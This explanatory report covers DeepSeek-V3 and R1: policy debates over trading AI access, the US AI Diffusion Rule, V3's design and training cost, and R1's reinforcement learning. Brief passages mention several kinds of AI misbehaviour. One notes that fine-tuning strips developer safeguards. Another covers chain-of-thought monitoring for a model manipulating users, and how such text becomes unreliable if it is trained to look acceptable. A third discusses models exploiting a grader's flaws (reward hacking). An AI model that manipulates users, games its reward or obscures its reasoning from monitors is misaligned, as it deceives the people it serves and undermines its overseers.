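# DeepSeek-V3 and R1: how withheld AI reasoning capability became freely available

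## What was withheld in late 2024, and why it was thought to have bargaining value

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In December 2024 it published DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, and in January 2025 it published DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download either one. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, R1 roughly matched o1, a model that the American company OpenAI had begun to sell four months earlier without disclosing its inner workings.

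By late 2024, a number of researchers and officials thought that a company or government with an advanced AI capability others lacked could offer access to it in return for promises about safety, security or foreign policy. The bargaining value of that access, meaning what the other side would give up for it, depends on how long that side must wait for a substitute and how good and cheap the substitute is. DeepSeek released a free substitute for o1 within months.

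### Weights, access and distillation

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, study it and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted in a 2024 report that Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, among others, had released such models, though not always their most advanced ones.

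People who have a model's released weights can adapt it well beyond the uses its developer had in mind. They can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data), compress it, or merge it with another model. NTIA pointed out that this typically takes much less money, skill and computing than training from scratch. Fine-tuning can also remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies once the weights are released.

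A developer can instead sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, while the weights stay on those computers. The developer can set a price, record what customers ask, and refuse service.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training adjusts its weights to favour outputs that earned a higher reward, for instance for a correct final answer.

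Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. It is a standing problem for anyone who sells API access, because the outputs are the product, and a customer who collects enough of them can use them to train a different model. The outputs make better training data if they include the reasoning as well as the answer.

### What OpenAI sold and what it kept

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and began selling an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), compared both with GPT-4o, the company's existing general-purpose model.

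| Test (one attempt per problem, except Codeforces) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert questions in physics, biology and chemistry | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (Elo rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

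OpenAI produced all of these figures itself, and it gave o1 the maximum computing time per answer unless it noted otherwise. For GPT-4o on AIME, the text of the announcement gives 12% and its appendix gives 9.3%. OpenAI also recruited people with PhDs to answer the GPQA questions. It found that o1 beat them, but warned that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects.

The gain was large but fairly narrow. Human raters who compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some ordinary language tasks. In September 2024, OpenAI was mostly selling skill at problems that have a definite answer.

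Customers did not get the strongest version of that skill. OpenAI published o1's scores in September but released the full model only in December, and later that month it announced a successor, o3, without releasing it. In October, paying customers had o1-preview, which solved 45% of the AIME problems, while OpenAI had o1, which solved 74%. Extra computing widened the gap, raising o1's score to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and to 93% when it ranked 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function that it did not describe.

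OpenAI released no weights for any of these models, and the announcement does not discuss the possibility. OpenAI disclosed more about its training method, but only in outline. Large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the first one failed. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per answer. The announcement does not give the algorithm, the problems or rewards that OpenAI used, or the model's size or cost. OpenAI's system card for the full model, a document about safety testing, describes the training in similarly general terms.

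Still, OpenAI revealed on the first day that reinforcement learning on chains of thought works, and that it keeps working with more compute. That information is valuable to any competitor deciding how to spend a research budget.

Of the things OpenAI withheld, the chain of thought is the only one whose concealment it explained at any length. Customers saw a model-written summary instead of the raw text. OpenAI's main argument was that developers can monitor a legible and faithful chain of thought for signs that, for example, a model is manipulating the user. This works only if they don't train the model to make the text look acceptable, since the text would then be unreliable evidence. Without that training, however, the text may contain things that OpenAI does not want users to see. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring. It acknowledged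 that the decision had disadvantages, and said it had tried to partly offset them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the hidden text in its answer.

"Competitive advantage" is the reason that bears on bargaining, since the monitoring argument would apply even to a company with no competitors. OpenAI did not elaborate, but it most likely feared distillation, in which a competitor could buy o1's full reasoning on many problems and use it to train a model. OpenAI published o1-preview's chain of thought for several difficult problems, so anyone could see what such reasoning looked like, but competitors could not get a large supply of it.

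OpenAI still charged API customers for the hidden reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The software developer Simon Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

OpenAI also chose its customers. At launch, it offered o1-preview in ChatGPT and, through the API, to "trusted" users. It served only countries on a published list, which did not include China. It could also end the service at any time, whereas anyone who downloaded R1 in January 2025 can still run it. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and a smaller version, o1-mini, from the API and marked o1 as deprecated, the usual step before withdrawal.

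### Access as something to trade

The bargaining idea depends on the difference between using a model and possessing it. Suppose one country has a model that another wants and cannot build. Once the first country hands over the weights, it has nothing left to withhold if the second breaks its promises. If it offers API access instead, it can watch for misuse, cut off access if the second country breaks its word, and keep the means of making the next model. But the threat to cut off access only works while the second country cannot get such a model elsewhere.

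The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a bank of reactor fuel that member states can buy from if their usual supply fails, which gives them less reason to learn to enrich uranium themselves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, cited the fuel bank as a model for one of the four institutions it sketched. This "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop or acquire advanced AI systems and distribute them, mainly so that poorer countries could benefit. "More speculatively", the researchers added, membership and access to the Collaborative's safe technology could be an incentive for countries to join a governance regime, in which they might accept stricter regulation and limits on military AI, for example. They also suggested that states taking part in a separate standard-setting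 body could get AI technology or computing resources, and that states outside it could have their AI products barred from other markets, much as governments keep out flights from jurisdictions without international aviation certification.

Robert Trager, one of the eleven, led another proposal in the same year that relied more heavily on trade. An international body would certify whole jurisdictions, and participating states would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could deny them specialised hardware. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, proposed a more openly geopolitical version in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, and to offer the benefits to a widening circle of countries in exchange for their support. In 2025, Dennis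 and colleagues surveyed arrangements of this kind under the name "benefit sharing".

Winter-Levy (2024), then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the approach a "strategy of leverage" in *The AI Export Dilemma*. He was describing other people's views. After dozens of interviews, he sorted the American debate into three camps, a division he called crude. Advocates of control wanted to keep the best chips and models within a small group of allies. Advocates of diffusion wanted to sell American technology as widely and as fast as possible. Advocates of leverage wanted to sell it country by country in exchange for concessions.

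Members of that camp disagreed over what to ask for. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted commitments about AI itself. A country that sought American chips or model weights might have to report AI incidents, protect the weights from theft, keep a register of advanced chips, or require data centres to identify their customers. Others would have asked for a much wider range of concessions, including distance from the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, votes at the United Nations, and military basing rights.

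The closest thing to a working example was Microsoft's partnership with G42, the leading technology company of the United Arab Emirates. G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, and the deal reportedly included security protocols. But the haggling also had a drawback. Microsoft repeatedly complained about long waits for export licences, and according to Emirati sources the Chinese government cited the delays as proof that the Americans were arrogant and unreliable.

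Winter-Levy also warned that every such deal depends on Washington judging its leverage correctly. Underrating what it has would mean giving away a strategic technology for minor concessions, while overrating how scarce American AI is would mean losing the deal, and probably the market too, to China. He reported that the leverage camp wanted to bargain soon, before Chinese chip production eroded the US advantage.

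That worry was about chips, the main subject of most of these proposals. A country that wants to replace American chips needs factories, which take years to build. But a model is a file, and the leverage it gives can end with a single upload by somebody else. The people who proposed to trade in access knew at least part of this. Ho and colleagues remarked that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They noted that some firms restrict API access to prevent imitation, and that widely deployed models may be hard to protect from it. They also cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold per year. At that rate, a competitor with a third of the leader's budget would trail by about a year on computing cost alone, provided it knew the method.

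The best-known measurement of the lag between the first closed model at a given level and the first open-weight model to reach it suggested a similar wait. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close rapidly. Someone planning a bargain at the end of 2024 could reasonably have counted on a year, although the published range started at about five months.

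### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration wrote some of this thinking into law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was the first American export control on AI models themselves. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, though exporters had until 15 May to comply with the new licence requirements.

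The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained on more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It controlled the weights because it judged them to be the part that a competitor could least easily reproduce. Other developers often know a model's architecture already, or can work it out, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. The Bureau used the operation count as a stand-in for capability and acknowledged that better measures might emerge. It chose that threshold because models below it were already on computers around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so a control on them, it wrote, "would be ineffective".

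Officials would presume that every application above the threshold should be denied. The main exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed allies. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) allowed these companies to keep controlled weights in secure facilities in most of the world, but not in China or the other countries under the strictest controls. The Bureau also claimed authority over weights that foreigners had trained abroad using chips subject to American export rules.

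Open-weight models needed no licence. According to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, neither did closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. The threshold could therefore rise. If somebody published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the rule would no longer cover closed models trained with between 10²⁶ and that number. A closed model derived from an open-weight one stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

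With this exemption, the Bureau in effect conceded that there is no point in withholding what anyone can download. But it tied the exemption to the number of computing operations used in training, while customers care about capability. If an open model had matched a closed one using far less computing, the threshold would not have moved, and the closed model would have remained under control even though its capability was no longer scarce. DeepSeek published R1 a week after the rule took effect, and as a foreign company publishing its own weights, it needed no American licence.

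The Bureau placed no new restrictions on using models through applications and APIs. It argued that controlling where weights and large clusters of chips were physically located would let people everywhere keep using even the most advanced models this way. The conditions for approved data centres, in AGORA's copy, also leave API access unrestricted, though it could become prohibited if the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. OpenAI had likewise let customers use o1 while keeping possession of the model. In contrast to the bargaining proposals, Washington asked foreign governments for nothing in return for this use.

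The rule did set conditions for larger chip allowances. Outside the listed allies and the countries of concern, each country could by default install chips with a combined rating of 790 million "total processing performance" up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security could as much as double that cap for a government that gave assurances about protecting the chips. Individual companies could qualify for much more. An approved company's allowance in any one country would grow from 633 million in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, but that country's government first had to reach an arrangement with Washington, and the company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese suppliers. Most of these terms were consistent with the approach of Winter-Levy's leverage camp.

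The Bureau set the company allowances at clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. It said the rule as a whole would, among other benefits, give officials and developers time to study each generation of models and prepare safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread. Both the chip schedule and the operation threshold thus depended on the assumption that computing power would continue to determine who was at the frontier, and that a year's lead in computing power would produce roughly a year's lead in capability.

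The Trump administration reversed course on the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, sooner than ArentFox Schiff had expected. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the rule, said it would formalise the rescission in the Federal Register, and promised a replacement. The Bureau's Federal Register entry for the rule links to a planned action titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" but not to a published notice of rescission. AGORA lists the rule as defunct.

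## DeepSeek-V3: a general model at a low reported training cost

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, an arm of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, in Hangzhou in 2023. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 appeared online on 25 December 2024 without an announcement or documentation. The download was 688 gigabytes (Willison, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*). DeepSeek (2024) announced the model the next day and called it "fully open-source", but it did not release the training data, so V3 is more accurately described as an open-weight model.

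V3 came with a licence that DeepSeek (2023) had written a year earlier. It gave anyone a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to run, alter and redistribute the weights, and to sell access to the model from their own computers. Users could also train other models on V3's output. The licence banned uses such as military applications and fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, and users had to pass these restrictions on with every copy. DeepSeek reserved the right to restrict use that broke the terms, "remotely or otherwise", though it probably could not reach a copy on somebody else's computer. It switched to the MIT License, a standard software licence, for an updated V3 in March 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this let developers modify and sell the model almost without limits.

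DeepSeek also sold API access, charging $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens from February 2025. Anthropic was charging $3 and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Willison.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek built the model, in far more detail than OpenAI had given about o1. Two of the main cost-saving ideas, mixture of experts and a compressed form of attention, came from V2, which DeepSeek had released earlier that year.

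### Mixture of experts

V3 passes each token through 61 layers. In every layer, an attention step collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. A conventional "dense" model uses all of its weights for every token. In 58 of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced the single feed-forward network with 257 small ones, called experts. One shared expert processes every token. For the other 256, the layer computes a score for how well each expert suits the token, and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. If *u* is the list of numbers that represents the token, the layer's output is

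*u* + S(*u*) + g₁E₁(*u*) + … + g₈E₈(*u*)

where S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the eight selected experts, and each g is an expert's score divided by the sum of the eight scores.

V3 therefore has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the company, estimates that training V3 takes 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's 72-billion-weight Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both of which are dense.

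The design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, since the computers must still hold all 671 billion weights. To serve many customers at once, DeepSeek generated text on groups of at least 320 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), and it acknowledged that its recommended set-up might be a burden for small teams. A single user needs much less hardware. Zhao and colleagues reported that the complete model could run on a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer GPU, at nearly 20 tokens per second.

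If the layers in a mixture of experts keep selecting the same few experts, the chips that hold those experts become a bottleneck and the other experts learn little. Developers usually prevent this with an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty during training for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias. The layer adds this bias to the expert's score when selecting the top eight experts, but not when deciding how much each selected expert's output counts. After each training step, the software lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised that of underloaded ones by the same amount.

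DeepSeek compared the two methods on a model with 229 billion weights. Without the auxiliary loss, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 40.2 to 46.3, and the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 70.7 to 74.5. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2. In much smaller models, an auxiliary loss that measured balance across a whole batch of texts worked as well as the bias. The benefit therefore seems to come from not forcing balance within each text, which lets experts specialise. DeepSeek still used a very weak auxiliary loss in V3 to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

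### Multi-head latent attention

When a model generates text, the attention step compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores a "key" and a "value", each a list of numbers, for every earlier token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and can take up much of a chip's memory.

Each of V3's 61 layers has 128 attention heads, which perform the comparison in parallel. Each head uses 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, so an ordinary cache would hold 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention instead stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which the model can rebuild the keys and values for all the heads. Another 64 numbers carry information about the token's position. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, compared with about 4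 million for the uncompressed version. The practical gain was smaller because other developers had already found ways to shrink the cache. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B, for example, let several heads share the same keys and values, and Zhao and colleagues gave their cache sizes as 328 and 516 kilobytes per token, respectively.

The compression requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated that attention takes about as much computation as the rest of V3 once a text reaches roughly 5,000 tokens, whereas in Llama 3 70B this happens at around 50,000. The compression saves memory when people use the model, which matters most for long texts, such as a reasoning model's chains of thought.

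### Multi-token prediction and 8-bit arithmetic

In pre-training, the first and by far the longest phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. DeepSeek added a small module that also predicts the token after that, so the model gets more feedback from the same text. In a test on a 229-billion-weight model, the module raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7, though the MMLU score fell from 67.5 to 66.6. After training, users can discard the module without affecting the main model, or use it to speed up generation. In that case, the module predicts an extra token and the main model checks it, accepting 85 to 90% of these predictions, which makes V3 about 1.8 times as fast.

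DeepSeek also did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values. Engineers normally scale a whole table of numbers to fit its largest entry into that range, so a single outlier can shrink all the other entries towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in groups of 128, or in blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights, so an outlier affected only its own group or block.

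A second problem was that the Nvidia H800 chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive operations, including attention and the selection of experts, at higher precision. In trial runs on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

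### Working around the H800's slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The Decoder reported that the H800's connections to other chips are much slower than those of the H100s in Western laboratories. Epoch AI put the H800's speed for a common type of transfer within a server at around 100 gigabytes per second, compared with 225 for the H100.

Slow links are a particular handicap for a mixture of experts. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so nearly every token had to travel to other chips and back in each of the 58 layers. Epoch AI estimated that sending 7,168 two-byte numbers per token to eight experts in each layer, for 14.8 trillion tokens, would move about 10²⁰ bytes and occupy the network between the servers for 11 days. The results must also be returned, and training requires a backward pass as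 well as a forward one, so communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days that pre-training lasted.

DeepSeek reduced the problem in several ways. It limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once for each server, then reaches its experts there over internal links that are about three times as fast. A scheduling method called DualPipe feeds text into the layers from both ends at once, so a chip can compute on one batch while the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication and wrote some of the code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips.

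Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* reported that some engineers doubted that all of this was new, because specialists in high-performance computing had been doing such optimisation for years. It still described V3 as extremely good for the amount of computation that went into it.

### Data and post-training

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in English and Chinese, with a higher proportion of mathematics and code than for V2. The company did not name its sources. The model learned from passages of about 4,000 tokens, and two short phases then extended the length it could handle to 128,000.

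In post-training, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on 1.5 million examples and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Many of the examples in mathematics, programming and logic were distilled from an unreleased R1-series model. The R1 answers were accurate but long-winded and poorly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models on a mixture of R1 answers and ordinary ones, then used the best of the specialists' answers to train V3.

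DeepSeek measured the effect of this distillation on V2.5, V3's predecessor. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the average answer grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens. V3 was not a reasoning model, but DeepSeek had trained it on the output of one a month before publishing R1.

### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek reported the cost of training V3 in GPU hours (one chip running for one hour) and converted them to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

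| Phase | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The pre-training figure is the 180,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek needed per trillion tokens, multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. The rental rate is less certain because DeepSeek did not disclose what its chips cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for H800s. At those rates, V3's GPU hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

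DeepSeek stated that the sum covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research or trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, because it counts only GPU hours. It almost certainly excludes the cost of training the R1-series model that supplied the examples for post-training. The 5,000 GPU hours listed for post-training amount to less than two and a half hours on the full cluster, whereas Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to turn V3 into R1 cost around $1 million.

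Such figures usually leave out much more spending than they include. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers that had recently gone public, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. If DeepSeek's share fell in the same range, a final run of $5.6 million would imply between $25 million and $58 million of research computing. This estimate is rough, because Denain and Wu compared about a year's spending with the final runs of all the models a company released, and DeepSeek may have been unusual.

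Comparisons with other companies' total budgets were therefore misleading. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars, and noted that Anthropic needed to raise billions because it also had to pay for experiments, data and staff. V3's training was still several times cheaper than that estimate. Denain and Wu also concluded that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leader could match the result for a fraction of the original cost.

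### Checking the figure

Outsiders can check the claim without access to DeepSeek's accounts. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token: two to make the prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For V3 this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

In estimates it labels as low-precision, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at 2.2 × 10²⁵ training operations, nearly seven times as many as V3, and GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than eleven times as many. V3 also used only about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a closed model. Less than three weeks before that rule took effect, DeepSeek had shown that the number of operations tracks capability only loosely.

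Epoch AI also checked whether DeepSeek's chips could have done this much work in the stated time. At full speed, 2,048 H800s can perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations in 55 days, so DeepSeek needed only about 23% of their theoretical capacity. Epoch AI considered this unspectacular and suggested that it was more puzzling that the run had been so expensive. It attributed the expense to communication between the model's experts, and found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs. Sceptics had argued that V3 performed too well for so little computation, because Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much and scored clearly lower. Epoch AI attributed the difference to V3's better design.

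Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, eleven times as many as V3, on a similar amount of text. That ratio is close to the tenfold difference in operations per token that Zhao and colleagues reported. Willison quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that this level of capability was supposed to need clusters of around 16,000 GPUs.

Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, separately checked the training cost using general formulas that predict it from a model's dimensions. He arrived at 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about 2.5 million GPU hours and $2.9 million. His dollar figure is lower than DeepSeek's mainly because he assumed a lower price per GPU hour. He concluded that V3 follows the known scaling laws and is especially economical among the designs they allow. The otherwise close match with DeepSeek's figures is partly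 luck, because he assumed that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, while DeepSeek had reported about 4,000. With the shorter passages, his formula gives roughly 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

These calculations make the reported GPU hours credible for a single training run. They cannot reveal how many other runs DeepSeek made first.

### V3's scores and shortcomings

DeepSeek compared V3 with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It ran the tests itself and limited every model to 8,192 tokens per answer.

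| Test (% correct) | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, broad academic knowledge | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert science questions | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems (with written reasoning) | 40.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
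| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions in English | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 64.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 |

V3's biggest leads were in mathematics, which DeepSeek credited to distillation from R1. Claude remained ahead on science questions and, by a wide margin, on practical software engineering. V3 was the weakest of the three on English facts and the strongest on Chinese ones, which DeepSeek attributed to devoting more of the training text to Chinese knowledge. V3 worked only with text (TechNode, 2024).

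Paul Gauthier, who runs the Aider Polyglot programming benchmark, independently tested V3 through the API and got 48.4%, close to the 49.6% that DeepSeek reported. V3 ranked second on his leaderboard, behind o1 and ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One of the models that V3 matched, GPT-4o, was a general-purpose model released about seven months earlier, in May 2024. SemiAnalysis pointed out that this was a long time given how quickly training methods were improving. OpenAI's reasoning models were still ahead of V3 on AIME at the end of December, though V3 came within six percentage points of o1-preview.

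## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning trained by reinforcement learning and published

DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, the version of V3 that had been pre-trained to continue text but not yet trained to answer questions. DeepSeek described the work in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper it released with the model. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025, and DeepSeek revised the original paper in January 2026. Most of what outsiders know about R1's training questions and its cost comes from these two later versions.

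OpenAI had not disclosed the problems, rewards or algorithm it used to train o1, so DeepSeek had to choose its own. People outside OpenAI do not know how closely DeepSeek's choices resemble OpenAI's.

### R1-Zero and its rewards

DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on examples of good answers before starting reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step. It argued that human-written answers are not always the best to learn from, because they often leave out the reflection and checking that a hard problem requires.

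In each round of training, the model received a question and a brief instruction to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The instruction did not recommend a way to reason. The model wrote several attempts, and software scored them by fixed rules. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final answer with the known solution, and for a programming problem, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. A correct attempt earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earned 0. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning between the markers, but the software did not score the content of the reasoning.

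According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming because the answers can be verified, whereas people's preferences about chatbot replies are subjective. Developers usually train a second neural network to grade such replies. DeepSeek decided against a grading network for R1-Zero because a model trained at large scale may learn to exploit the grader's flaws (reward hacking), and because retraining the grader would have taken more computing.

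According to later versions of the paper, DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 software bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The set had fewer than 90,000 questions in total, which is tiny compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training text.

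R1-Zero had no worked examples in this phase, but DeepSeek acknowledged in the *Nature* paper that its base model, V3-Base, had already been trained on a large amount of written-out reasoning from the web, including some answers generated by OpenAI's models. V3-Base could therefore produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

### How GRPO works

The algorithm that adjusts the weights is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and DeepSeek's researchers had introduced it in earlier work. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, that answer's "advantage" is

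Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

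Rarer results get larger adjustments. If a fraction p of the answers is right, each right answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single right answer among eight gets +2.65. When seven of the eight are right, each of them gets only +0.38, and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, there is no difference between them to learn from, so the model learns nothing from the question. The base model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before this method can train it to do so reliably.

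GRPO adjusts the weights to maximise the average, over all the answers in a group, of

min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model gives to answer i, divided by the probability the model gave it before the update. The "clip" function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a right answer is 1 + ε times as probable as before, raising its probability further brings no extra reward, which keeps a handful of samples from changing the model too much. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. The model has to change a lot over thousands of training steps, so DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the current model.

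The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This network takes a lot of memory and computing, and the prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO avoids the second network by comparing each answer with the others in its group.

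DeepSeek compared GRPO and PPO on a small model with 16 billion weights. With one parameter at its default setting, PPO did considerably worse on competition mathematics, but after careful tuning it nearly matched GRPO. GRPO therefore mainly saved computing and effort, and a developer with the resources to run and tune PPO might have reached a similar result.

### What changed during training

At the start of training, R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 attempts at each. By the end it solved 71.0% according to the January 2025 paper, or 77.9% according to the later versions. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%. The September version of o1 had scored 74.4% on single attempts and 83.3% using the most common answer.

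R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands on average, although the reward did not favour length. Longer reasoning presumably led to correct answers more often, so training made it more common. DeepSeek also suspected that PPO's penalty for changes in the model can limit answer length, which GRPO avoids.

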